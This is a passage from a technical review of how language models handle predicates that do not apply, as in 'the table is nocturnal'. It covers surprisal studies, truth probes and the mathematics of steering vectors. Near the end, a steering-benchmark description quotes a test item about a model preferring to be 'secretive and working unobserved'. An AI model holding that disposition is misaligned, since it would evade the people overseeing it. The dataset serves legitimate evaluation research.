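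The second experiment tested whether the listeners had merely got used to the word "yacht" or had stopped paying attention to silly stories. In one story, a woman sees a dancing peanut with a big smile, singing about a girl he has just met. The fifth sentence then says either that the peanut was in love or that it was salted. "Salted", which is true of many peanuts, produced the larger N400. Neither word had appeared earlier in the story, so repetition cannot explain the difference, and listeners who had stopped paying attention would not have reacted to "salted".

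These results have at least two explanations, which Werning and Cosentino (2017) contrast. The pragmatic explanation is that "in love" is easy to process because the listener has worked out that this peanut has feelings. The other is that "in love" is easy simply because it is similar in meaning to "singing", "girl" and "crazy about her", whatever the sentence is about. Van Berkum (2008) argues from other experiments that associations between words cannot fully account for effects of this kind. The listeners' reports also support the pragmatic explanation. Almost all said they had pictured cartoon characters, so they had accommodated living yachts and peanuts. One had taken "peanut" to be a person's nickname, which is closer to coercion.

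The N400 cannot show whether listeners checked a category at any point, because plain falsehoods produce much the same response, as the experiment with the white and sour trains showed. It does show that a predicate can go from odd to expected within a few sentences. In a story about furniture that wakes at midnight, "nocturnal" might well be easier to process than "oak".

### The same stories on language models

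Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, translated the stories into English and tested ten models on them, ranging from 117 million to 30 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old. The researchers replaced the N400 with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a word. A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has 10 bits.

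The models showed the same overall pattern as people. At the first mention, an object such as an oar had much higher surprisal than a person such as a sailor, but by the third sentence the two were close. The remaining difference was still statistically significant for most of the models, and only the largest matched people in showing no significant difference. In the peanut-style stories, every model gave the adjective that suited the story a lower average surprisal than the one that suited the object. After several sentences about a diamond that eats erasers and sings, "foolish" was more probable than "valuable", while "valuable" was more probable without the story.

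Hanna and colleagues warn that a model could produce these results without tracking whether anything is alive. Transformers, the type of network they tested, contain components that copy earlier text, so the second "oar" may be probable only because the word appeared earlier. In the diamond story, a model could predict "foolish" from the story's overall content without taking the diamond into account. Other researchers had already built a simple model that does this. The explanation from similarity of meaning raises the same difficulty, except that researchers cannot ask a model what it pictured.

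They therefore tried much shorter texts, such as "The chair spoke and began to", in which a single verb suggests that the object is alive. They compared the model's probabilities for the next word with those after "The woman began to", or another human subject, and those after "The chair began to". To measure how far the probabilities O after the odd sentence were from the probabilities A after the human one, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

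D(A‖O) = Σ_w A(w) log (A(w) / O(w))

The sum runs over every possible next word w. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows when words that are likely after the human subject are unlikely after the odd sentence. Over 10,000 such texts, adding the verb brought the probabilities closer to those after the human subject in every model.

Individual examples varied widely. After "The kilt commented and started to", the likeliest continuations included "walk" and "laugh". After "The telephone sighed and began to", the likeliest was "ring", and the model described a dime that had retired as "rare" and "valuable". In the last two cases the model continued as though the verb had not made the object a person. The variation is evidence that the model used the noun, because a model that ignored it would have continued in much the same way for every object. But "laugh"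 is generally likely after "commented", so using short texts reduces the problem of context without removing it.

### Unlikely, impossible or nonsense

A high surprisal can mean that a word is rare, that the event is unlikely, or that the predicate does not apply. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested whether a model's probabilities differ between such cases. They wrote 70 sentence beginnings and gave each four endings. A probable ending describes an ordinary event, an improbable ending describes an unusual one, and an impossible ending describes one that breaks a law of nature. An inconceivable ending puts an abstract noun where the sentence needs a physical thing, so it is hard to say what would count as the event happening.

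They first asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable. Another 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Category | Chilling a drink using ... | Answers that matched the category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
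| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People could usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they called an impossible event nonsense in about a quarter of answers. Yet they rated both kinds as almost equally unlikely, with no statistically detectable difference. So they probably don't sort events by estimating how likely each one is and calling the least likely nonsense. Hu and colleagues compare the alternative to a type error in a computer program. A program for square roots can work on 45, but it stops if given the word "dog", because a word has no square root.

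The language models did separate the two categories by probability. In three sizes of GPT-2 and two of Llama 3, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word frequency cannot explain this, because the inconceivable endings were on average the most common of the four kinds in a large collection of text. Simple counts of which words follow which cannot explain it either, because a model built only from such counts, over 2.6 trillion tokens, did not separate the four categories.

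This still leaves open what the neural models compute. They could treat nonsense as something like a type error, or they could place it on a single scale of probability, a little below impossibility. Hu and colleagues think the single scale better explains the models and that people may well use something like a type error, but their data do not settle the matter.

The researchers told the participants to read everything literally, but there is no reliable way to restrict a model's probabilities to literal meanings. "Washing your hair with applause" could be a metaphor, and "baking a cake inside a freezer" could describe making a dessert that sets in the cold. Some of the probability that a model gives to a category mistake therefore belongs to its repaired readings. The same would be true of "The table is nocturnal" if the model's training data included fairy tales and furniture reviews,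 since much of that text would support one repair or another.

A more basic difference between the table and these materials is that every inconceivable ending in the study is abstract, like "yesterday" or "a sigh", whereas a table is as concrete as an owl. The natural comparison for the table would be an ordinary falsehood such as "The robin is nocturnal", and none of the four categories quite fits that description.

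### Looking for the distinction inside the model

The probability of a sentence depends on many things besides whether it makes sense, so a model might represent the distinction internally even if it shows only faintly in the output. *Is This Just Fantasy?* looks for it in the activations. It uses the sentences and the four categories from Hu and colleagues, and computes a difference-of-means vector for each pair of categories, such as "impossible" and "inconceivable", from the activations at the final full stop.

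They then use the vector v to sort new pairs of sentences. If x₊ and x₋ are the activations for the two sentences of a pair, the vector sorts the pair correctly when

x₊ · v > x₋ · v

that is, when the sentence from the first category lies further along the vector. The researchers tried this on eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, and compared it with sorting by sentence probability, by random directions and by the main directions in which activations vary. Three other collections of sentences served as the test. Some of these contain a different kind of category mistake, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", in which a thing does something that only a person can do.

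In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every pair of categories that the test collections allowed, sometimes by a wide margin. The clearest gains came on sentences chosen to mislead. For example, a microscope has more to do with scientific research than a traveller does, but only the traveller could fund it. Sentence probability was systematically higher for the microscope, while the vectors usually got these pairs right.

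The vectors also predicted human judgements better than sentence probabilities did. For example, 5% of people thought that someone could clean a cloud. A statistical model fitted to people's answers on other sentences predicted 9% from Gemma 2 9B's vectors and 57% from Gemma's sentence probabilities.

Models below 2 billion parameters gave weaker and less consistent results. Their vectors were worse than sentence probability at distinguishing probable sentences from inconceivable ones. The paper takes this to mean that these models have no single direction that covers both replacing a physical object with an abstraction and replacing a person with a thing. If so, small models may respond to each kind of misfit separately, and a general notion of "does not apply" may appear only in larger models. The gap at 2 billion parameters was found in only eleven models, so it does not establish a fixed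 threshold.

For the question about the table, the important comparison is between impossible and inconceivable sentences, which are about equally unlikely, though only the inconceivable ones are category mistakes. None of the three test collections contains both categories, so the researchers could check this vector only on held-out sentences from the collection used to produce it. In that collection, the inconceivable endings are abstract and the impossible ones mostly concrete, so the vector might simply measure how abstract the last words are. The paper's analysis gives some reason to suspect this, because a sentence's position along the vector correlated with how easy people found it to picture and how much it made them think of physical objects and places. A sentence about a nocturnal table would be rather easy to picture, even though it is a category mistake.

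The vector for probable versus inconceivable has passed a harder test, because it also worked on "The laptop bought the teacher," where both nouns are concrete. But that sentence is extremely unlikely as well as having a predicate that does not apply, so the result does not show which of these two properties the vector represents.

In the paper's steering test, the researchers added a vector, multiplied by 3 or 5, at every token while Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B completed short sentence beginnings. For each beginning, they took the five most likely next tokens and let the model continue each one for up to four more tokens. Without a vector, Gemma completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" and "bottle of milk". With the vector for impossible events, its completions included "video game" and "snake".

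Steering with the vector for inconceivable events produced "smile" and "team", and it also produced "smile" after "Someone fixed the car with a". That sentence makes ordinary sense if "with" introduces a manner rather than a tool, so it is not a category mistake. Other completions contained scraps of web-page code. Surprisal, measured by the unsteered model, rose in the expected order, but almost any disturbance would raise it. The paper compared the vectors only with no vector, so we can't tell how much of the rise a random vector of the same length would have produced. It also reports no human judgements of the completions. These results are evidence that the vectors affect the output, but only weak evidence that they control whether it makes sense.

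### True, false and neither

Another way to look for "does not apply" in a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations. Many probes for truth assume a single axis with true statements at one end and false ones at the other. Such a probe has to put "The table is nocturnal" somewhere on that axis, presumably with the falsehoods or in the middle with the uncertain cases.

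In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes with a third class, "neither", alongside "true" and "false", on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements covered city locations, the uses of medicines and word meanings. The three-way probes could separate all three classes, whereas the usual two-way probes often labelled "neither" statements as true or false with high confidence. The directions for "true" and "false" were far from exact opposites. A model can evidently carry a third signal that a true–false axis would miss.

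The third signal is for something else, however. The "neither" statements contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A city is exactly the sort of thing that has a location, so the predicate applies and the model just has no information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" in these terms. If K is what the model has learned, a statement φ counts as neither when K gives too little support both to φ and to its negation:

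P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

where ζ and ξ are thresholds. "The table is nocturnal" could fail this definition. A model might give strong support to "The table is not nocturnal", on the grounds that it is a table, and the statement would then count as false. The probe may also be responding partly to the unfamiliar spelling of the invented names. A better test for our purposes would use familiar words throughout and include "The table is diurnal", since a model that treats the predicate as inapplicable should handle "nocturnal" and "diurnal" alike.

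*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a smaller study, looks for a general signal that something is wrong with a sentence. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements built from 17 contradictions, paradoxes and philosophical puzzles, including 17 sensible sentences for comparison. A probe separated the sensible statements from the rest with 0.79 accuracy (chance is 0.5), while classifiers that used only the words or the length did little better than chance. When asked to name the problem, the model called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, including 8 of the sensible ones. Lee suggests that the model detects that something is wrong more readily than it identifies what. Such a signal could well respond to the nocturnal table too, but none of the statements tested this directly. The sensible sentences were also all written as controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference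 between the two groups.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on faulty sentences than on sound ones. They covered 13 kinds of fault, including a verb with the wrong kind of subject or object, as in "Lisa was kissed by the blouses". If the features detect faults and make only faulty sentences less probable, switching them off should make only those sentences more probable. In GPT-2, switching them off also made the sound sentences more probable, by about half as much. Across six models, only one kind of fault in one model passed all the criteria. The features seem to affect how probable sentences are in general, although this method could have missed a detector spread over several layers.

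### What noticing a misfit would take

Suppose a researcher adds a "nocturnal" vector while a model continues "The oak table stands by the window and". We could say that the model detects the misfit if its later layers combine the information that the text is about a table with the information that "nocturnal" applies only to things with a daily pattern of activity, and if the result changes what the model writes. The model might then continue as it would have without the vector, or make "nocturnal" fit by starting a fairy tale or mentioning who uses the table at night.

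Language models clearly have the first piece of information, and they are sensitive to the second when the predicate is in the text. The results from Hu and colleagues and from the larger models in *Is This Just Fantasy?* are hard to explain otherwise. But the model reads the predicate in all of these experiments, whereas during steering it receives a vector. A vector made by subtracting robin activations from owl activations may not encode the requirement at all, because owls and robins both meet it.

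The layer at which the researcher adds the vector also matters. If the model compares subject and predicate in an earlier layer, the vector is added too late to affect that comparison. The probe in Lee's study worked best at layer 18 of 34, and *Is This Just Fantasy?* finds that inconceivable sentences become distinguishable earlier in the network than the other categories. Neither result shows where the comparison happens for a property like "nocturnal", so a test would have to try several layers.

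There is least evidence that a signal for "does not apply" affects the output. A probe can read information that the model never uses. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether their directions for truth change a model's answers, but not their direction for "neither". The steering test in *Is This Just Fantasy?* pushes a model toward nonsense, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same direction to avoid nonsense.

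A model may not need such a signal to write sensibly about tables. "The table is nocturnal" is very improbable in a furniture catalogue, and an unsteered model would avoid it for that reason alone. If low probability is the only safeguard, a large enough steering coefficient should overcome it, and the model would then call the table nocturnal without any repair.

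## What a steering direction is defined to do, and where the definition stops

People usually want a "nocturnal" vector to make nocturnal things more likely and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers at the University of Chicago have formalized this goal in definitions and theorems. The theorems cover the choice between words such as "owl" and "robin", but they don't determine how often the model writes about animals at all.

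### Odds between paired words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, work with the readout step at the end of the model. Call the last activation h. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector u(y), and the probability of y is

P(y) = exp(h · u(y)) / Σ exp(h · u(y′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This formula is the softmax. If someone adds αv to h, the exponent for each token grows by α times v · u(y), the projection of v on that token. The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

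steered odds of y₁ against y₀ = unsteered odds × exp(α v · (u(y₁) − u(y₀)))

At the final layer, a steering vector multiplies the odds of one word against another by a factor that does not depend on the text. A vector that multiplies the odds of "owl" against "robin" by 55 in a text about birds also multiplies them by 55 in a text about a table.

Park and colleagues define a concept as something about the output that can vary while the rest stays fixed, and specify it by pairs of outputs. The pairs for the concept male⇒female include "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen". Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Sex and language are causally separable, since English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because no output can be the French version and the Russian version at once.

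Two of the paper's theorems matter here. Theorem 2.2 assumes that the differences u(Y₁) − u(Y₀) for all pairs of a concept W point in one direction, g. Then

log-odds of Y₁ against Y₀, given that the output is one of the two = k h · g

where k is a positive number that depends on the pair. A single direction thus gives the model's preference for "queen" over "king" and for "woman" over "man".

Theorem 2.5 is about steering. It concerns a vector v for the concept W, and any concept Z that is causally separable from W. Writing Y(w, z) for the output with those values of W and Z:

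- P(Y(1, z) | Y(0, z) or Y(1, z)) increases with the coefficient α;
- P(Y(w, 1) | Y(w, 0) or Y(w, 1)) does not change with α.

If W is male⇒female and Z is English⇒French, steering W raises the odds of "queen" against "king" and of "reine" against "roi", but does not change the odds of "roi" against "king". Both results follow from the formula for steered odds, because the projection of v on the difference between the two words' vectors is positive for W pairs and zero for Z pairs.

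The researchers tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Of 27 concepts, mostly verb forms, other word forms and translations, all except thing⇒part had a consistent direction. After "Long live the", adding the male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king". At the largest coefficient, "lady", "woman" and "women" were also among the five most likely words. The theorem allows this because sex and rank are causally separable, so the vector should raise the odds of both "woman" and "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "woman" against "queen".

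### Two empty cells

Both parts of Theorem 2.5 assume that the output is one of a given pair of words. The next word after "Next to the oak table stood a" is hardly ever "owl" or "robin". The theorem still holds there, but it only describes how the model would choose between those two words if it had to pick one. It doesn't limit how likely either word is to appear.

This matters more because the theorem guarantees that steering "nocturnal or diurnal" leaves the choice between English and French unchanged, but does not guarantee the same for the choice between animals and furniture. The guarantee requires the two concepts to be causally separable, which means they can vary freely. "Nocturnal or diurnal" and "animal or furniture" cannot, because an owl is a nocturnal animal and a robin a diurnal one, but no word means nocturnal furniture or diurnal furniture. The theorem therefore does not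 rule out an off-target effect (a change in something other than the steered concept) on whether the model writes about animals. This is an inference from the definitions, since Park and colleagues do not discuss such a case.

"Heavy or light" fills all four cells, with elephants and mice as the animals and wardrobes and stools as the furniture. Cells can be empty when a concept has a presupposition. If "nocturnal" presupposes a daily pattern of activity, things without one, such as furniture, have neither a nocturnal nor a diurnal version. One could fill those cells by coercion, with "nightstand" as nocturnal furniture and "breakfast table" as diurnal. But that would be a different concept, and the theorem does not require the difference between "nightstand" and "breakfast table" to point the same way as the difference between "owl" and "robin".

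### Three vectors that agree about owls

Suppose a model has only four possible next words after "Next to the oak table stood a", and someone steers it with a coefficient of 2. The three vectors below differ only in their projections onto those four words.

| | Unsteered | Vector A | Vector B | Vector C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on owl | | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| Projection on robin | | −1 | +2 | −1 |
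| Projection on lamp | | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Projection on chair | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of chair | 60% | 60% | 46% | 17% |
| Probability of lamp | 39.98% | 39.96% | 31% | 83% |
| Probability of owl | 0.01% | 0.07% | 23% | 0.02% |
| Probability of robin | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| Odds of owl against robin | 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

All three vectors have a projection on "owl" that is 2 higher than on "robin", so each multiplies the odds of "owl" over "robin" by exp(4), or about 55. Odds between two outputs in the concept's domain are called within-domain odds. By that measure the three are equally good "nocturnal" vectors, but a reader would notice no change with A, find an animal in almost a quarter of continuations with B, and read mostly about lamps with C.

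The domain probability, the total probability of the words in the domain, separates B from A. The softmax formula also determines how it changes:

steered odds of the domain = unsteered odds × (M_in / M_out)

M_in is the average of exp(α v · u(y)) over the words in the domain, weighted by their unsteered probabilities, and M_out is the same average over all other words. The ratio is about 3.8 for A, 1,500 for B and 1.06 for C. Vector C hardly changes the domain probability, although it affects the text more than B does. An experimenter who tracked only owls, robins and the total for animals would miss this effect.

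Vector A also has an effect, but its ratio of 3.8 is small compared with odds of one in 5,000. At a coefficient of 8, vector A too would raise the owl's probability to 23 per cent. Because the effect grows exponentially with the coefficient, a word with a positive projection eventually becomes far more probable than words with zero projection, however improbable it was at the start. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of other words, and few of their projections are likely to be exactly zero.

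### What the contrast pairs cancel

Vector A is an attribute vector, which separates things within a domain. Vector B is A plus three times a category vector, which represents membership in the domain and projects +1 on both animals and 0 on the furniture. The choice of contrast pairs largely determines how much of each kind goes into a steering vector.

As an idealisation, suppose that the activation for a text about an owl is a sum of parts for ordinary prose, for animals and for nocturnal habits. A text about a robin has the same parts for prose and animals, plus one for diurnal habits. A text about a table has the part for prose and one for furniture. Then

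owl − robin = nocturnal − diurnal

owl − table = nocturnal + animal − furniture

Subtracting robins from owls cancels what the animals share and leaves an attribute vector, here for being nocturnal. Subtracting tables from owls keeps the animal component and also steers away from furniture. The same mistake is harder to notice when someone contrasts texts about nocturnal animals with a random sample of ordinary text. Most of that sample would not be about animals, so the resulting vector would probably behave like the owls-minus-tables vector.

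Contrasting owls with robins is the better choice, but it does not guarantee vector A. The subtraction removes only the features that both sets of texts have to the same degree. If most of the nocturnal examples are mammals and most of the diurnal ones are birds, the vector will partly be a mammal vector. If the texts about owls mention moonlight and lit windows, it may favour "lamp", as C does. Contrasting "The owl is nocturnal" with "The owl is diurnal" instead would keep the animal fixed, but the first sentence is true and the second false, so the vector could also encode truth unless the set includes the same two sentences about a robin.

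None of these recipes controls how the vector affects text about furniture. Adding the same sentences about tables to both sides of the contrast would not help, because they would cancel out.

### Animals, birds and right angles

A concept such as "is an animal" has no natural opposite, so the 2024 theorems, which need pairs, don't cover it. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends them by representing each concept with the set of tokens it is true of. One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, as the set for "bird" lies inside the set for "animal". The paper requires a concept's vector to raise the concept's probability without changing any concept that is subordinate to it or causally separable from it. Steering toward "animal" must therefore not change the relative probability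 of mammals and birds.

The definition does not require steering to leave the probability of a parent concept unchanged. For a vector that contrasts diurnal with nocturnal animals, the parent concept is "animal", which is neither subordinate to the contrast nor causally separable from it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, read the theory more broadly, as implying that steering between "bird" and "fish" should not change the probability that the output is an animal.

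Even the theory's ideal vector does not meet that stronger requirement. According to Theorem 4 of the 2025 paper, a perfect vector for "is nocturnal" has the same positive projection on every nocturnal word and a projection of zero on every other word. The vector for the contrast is the "nocturnal" vector minus the "diurnal" vector, which is vector A if both have the same strength. Suppose A is applied to a text about birds in which "robin" has a probability of 60 per cent, "owl" 1 per cent, and words for other things 39 per cent. At a coefficient of 2, "robin" loses much more probability than "owl" gains, so the total probability of naming a bird drops from 61 to about 28 per cent. At a coefficient of 8, it is 99 per cent.

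Like a sparse-autoencoder feature, the ideal vector for "is nocturnal" gives robins and tables the same value, zero. The contrast vector separates them, because robins have a negative projection and tables have a projection of zero. But an animal active at twilight would also have a projection of zero, so zero means "neither nocturnal nor diurnal" whether or not the word is in the domain.

To check that such vectors exist, the researchers took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 70 per cent of each category's words to estimate its vector in the model Gemma 2B. The projections of the held-out words were mostly close to the predicted value, and those of random words were near zero. WordNet groups animals by kind and not by habits, so "nocturnal" was not among the categories.

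In another test, steering with the plant⇒animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only −0.06 on average. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, and a shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds for a pair of words by more than three. This test measures how steering between broad categories affects a contrast within one of them. A "nocturnal" vector would need the reverse test, which would steer a contrast within animals and measure the change in the total probability of animal words.

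The paper's best-known result is that, if the ideal vectors exist, the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal". Angles depend on the coordinates, though, and stretching the space of token vectors can change them without changing any probability, as long as the activations are adjusted to match. The researchers therefore fix the coordinates by whitening, a rescaling that removes the correlations between the components of the token vectors. In these coordinates, the predicted right angles appear approximately throughout WordNet.

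*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that near-right angles would appear almost anywhere. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is zero when they are at right angles, and for two random vectors with n components its size is typically about 1/√n, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 components of Gemma 2B. After whitening, words for joy looked unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories such as "toaster, penguin, jelly" produced the same pictures as animals did, and so did token vectors from an untrained model. If a model had at least as many components as tokens, whitening could put all the token vectors at right angles to one another, and the theorem about hierarchies would then hold for any hierarchy, even a made-up one.

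The 2025 paper includes two controls against this objection. One replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the right angles disappeared. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result is close to automatic. The test measures the angle between "child minus parent" and "parent", which is a right angle only if their dot product is zero. If the supposed parent r is unrelated to the child c, then (c − r) · r is roughly −|r|², which cannot be zero.

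In the other control, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words and estimated each category using a separate random draw of 70 per cent of its words. The right angles remained with the real vectors but not with the shuffled ones, so words for animals do seem to have something in common in the model. This does not show that the model keeps "animal" fixed when someone steers within the category.

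Nava and Wyart give a simpler explanation of the pattern. They assume only that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text, and calculate the vectors a basic word-embedding method would learn from those statistics. The main directions separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish. The same test gives nearly right angles between parents and children, much as in Gemma, but they are not exactly 90 degrees even without noise. A small overlap could matter for steering. If a "nocturnal" vector had a projection just 0.3 higher on animals than on furniture, a coefficient of 2 would multiply the odds of an animal over furniture by 1.8, but a coefficient of 20 would multiply them by about 400.

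### Probability that leaves the pairs

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, the Chicago group's most recent paper, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) deal directly with probabilities. They observe that the odds between two words can stay constant while both probabilities change a great deal. They divide the vocabulary into pairs of words that express a concept and neutral words. After "He is my", ideal steering toward "female" would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged.

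Ordinary steering often falls short of this. The researchers steered Gemma 3 4B from plain verbs toward third-person forms in a sentence about taxpayer costs that broke off after "to build and". On the way from "maintain" to "maintains", a significant share of the probability went to the neutral word "to". The birds disappear from the invented text about birds in a similar way, as the probability of the old word falls before that of the new one has risen.

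They note that ordinary steering can avoid the leak if nearly all the probability starts on paired words and the vector has a higher projection on every paired word than on any neutral word. Vector B meets the second condition. In the text about birds, it would raise the domain probability from 61 to 99 per cent, so the steered model would keep writing about birds. At least in this simple model, the property that keeps a text inside the domain on topic also brings the domain into unrelated text, as with the owls in the text about the oak table.

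The paper's alternative, dual steering, is meant to make the smallest change to the output probabilities that gives the concept the desired strength. Under the paper's assumptions, it keeps the probabilities of everything except the concept as close as possible to the original. Applied to the oak table, it would ideally only redistribute the 0.02 per cent between "owl" and "robin". This is perhaps the clearest mathematical version of steering that has no effect where the concept does not apply.

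The calculation may break down in such a case because it depends on how the token vectors vary under the model's current probabilities. If the model is almost certain to write "father" or "uncle", there is hardly any variation between male and female words, and the equation for the next step may have no solution. Likewise, if the model is almost certain to write "chair" or "lamp", there is hardly any variation between "owl" and "robin". The failure could be a sign that the concept does not apply, but it can also happen when the concept does apply, as with "father" and "uncle". The researchers add a small correction that makes the output less certain until the concept varies again. For the table, this might mean making unlikely words more likely before steering can begin.

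Nobody has checked what steering does outside a concept's domain, because the language-model experiments used only texts to which the concept applied. For each concept, the researchers kept contexts in which the three most likely tokens belonged to the concept's token pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70 per cent. In those contexts, dual steering preserved the pairs' total probability better than ordinary steering, although ordinary steering also did fairly well for several concepts when the vector was a difference of means.

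### A value for every object

In the models described so far, a concept is a direction and a word can have a projection of zero on it. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, adds a threshold. An object with vector x has attribute m if

x · d ≥ τ

where d is the direction for the attribute and τ its threshold. The objects that have the attribute fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept such as "bird" is the overlap of several half-spaces, for instance those for having feathers and laying eggs. A softer version replaces the sharp boundary with a probability that rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

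Any vector has a projection on any direction, so even a table gets some value for "nocturnal", just as it would from a probe with a single true–false axis. The half-space model has no separate value for "undefined". Neither does formal concept analysis, the theory Xiong builds on, which starts from a grid of objects and attributes where each entry is yes or no.

One could add the missing distinction by treating "has a daily pattern of activity" as an attribute with its own half-space. "Nocturnal" would then apply only to objects inside that half-space, much as a predicate makes sense only if its presupposition holds. But steering would not include this check, since it moves an activation along d whichever half-spaces it is in.

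Xiong's data do not test what happens outside a domain. They cover animals, plants, food, events and cognition. For each domain, a language model proposed suitable attributes and then labelled the objects. The data include labels for whether animals can fly, for example, but not for whether ideas can.

### Before the last layer

Park and colleagues' theorems hold only for the final layer. People usually steer at earlier layers, and Lee and colleagues cite a broad study in which steering a 28-layer model worked best at the 15th layer. They regard it as an open problem why concepts look most linear in the middle layers when the theory concerns the final one.

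The difference matters for the oak table because the later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the softmax. For a small push, the change in the final activation is approximately

αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how the final activation responds to small changes at the earlier layer. J depends on the text. The vector that reaches the softmax can therefore have different projections on "owl", "robin" and "lamp" in a text about birds and in a text about a table. A vector that behaves like A in one could behave like B or C in the other, or have almost no effect. The fixed factor of 55 also no longer carries over from one text to the next.

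One cannot tell from a probe what a steering vector will do. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that they are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A steering vector computed as a difference of means is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for reading a value from an activation. When a matrix A changes the coordinates, the displacement v becomes Av, but the probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw. Converting one into the other requires a choice of geometry, such as the one that whitening provides at the final layer. So even if a probe correctly read "not an animal" from the middle of a model, we could not work out from the probe alone how to steer without introducing animals.

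Some direct evidence comes from earlier layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) steered four models to place an entity in a different category, such as making "Tokyo" part of France. They then asked about the larger regions, which they had not edited directly. The answers should stay "Eastern Asia" and "Asia" if the edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, but change to "Western Europe" and "Europe" if it moves Tokyo to France.

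With the researchers' own method, Llama 3.1 8B kept the shared larger region in 85 per cent of such cases about places. When the region should have changed, it gave the new region a higher probability than the old one in 55 to 63 per cent of cases. A cruder method kept the shared region slightly more often, apparently mainly because its edits had less effect. The researchers also learned the mapping between entities and their categories from one subject area, such as organisms, and used it to steer in another, such as people. The mapping still helped identify the right category, but steering with it worked much less well, and for some pairs of subject areas it almost never worked.

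Replacing Japan with China is like replacing "diurnal" with "nocturnal": the parent category should stay the same. The 85 per cent result suggests that an edit within a category often doesn't change the parent category, even in the middle of a model. But Tokyo is the kind of thing that can be in a country, so the concept always applied. The test also checked only whether the shared region remained the most likely of a set of candidate answers, so it didn't measure how much probability went to words outside that set.

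## What reports of failed steering show

Steering often fails even when researchers write the test questions to suit the concept. Since 2024 several groups have measured how often this happens and looked for the reasons. Their reports contain very little evidence about what steering does when the concept does not apply to the input, as with the oak table, because almost every study kept to inputs to which the concept applied.

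### Forty traits and a slope

In 2024, Tan and colleagues were the first to measure how a steering vector's effect varies between inputs. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them from a collection written by a language model, with 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 traits. The traits include interest in music, belief in Hinduism, short-sighted planning and willingness to accept a new goal. Another trait is the belief that no human is watching. One question for it asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". The choices are "(A) No" and "(B) Yes", and B shows the trait.

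For each trait, the researchers made a difference-of-means vector from 40 per cent of the questions and tested it on another 50 per cent, in chat versions of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion). Their score starts from the logit of each answer, which is the exponent in the softmax formula. If y₊ is the answer that shows the trait and y₋ is the other one, then

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

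is the logarithm of the odds of y₊ against y₋. They computed m at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability of the question. With a slope of 2, raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the trait it is supposed to produce.

Slopes varied widely between traits and between questions about the same trait. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Part of the variation came from the answer format rather than the traits. The researchers had randomised which letter went with which answer to prevent a simple bias towards "B", but some vectors still worked better when the answer showing the trait was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B. There were similar differences between "Yes" and "No". These two format effects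 explained a large part of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

A poor choice of layer does not seem to explain the failures. The researchers had picked one layer per model, and when they searched all the layers again for the datasets where steering worked worst, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already picked. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) also reports that steering failed for many behaviours at every layer and strength.

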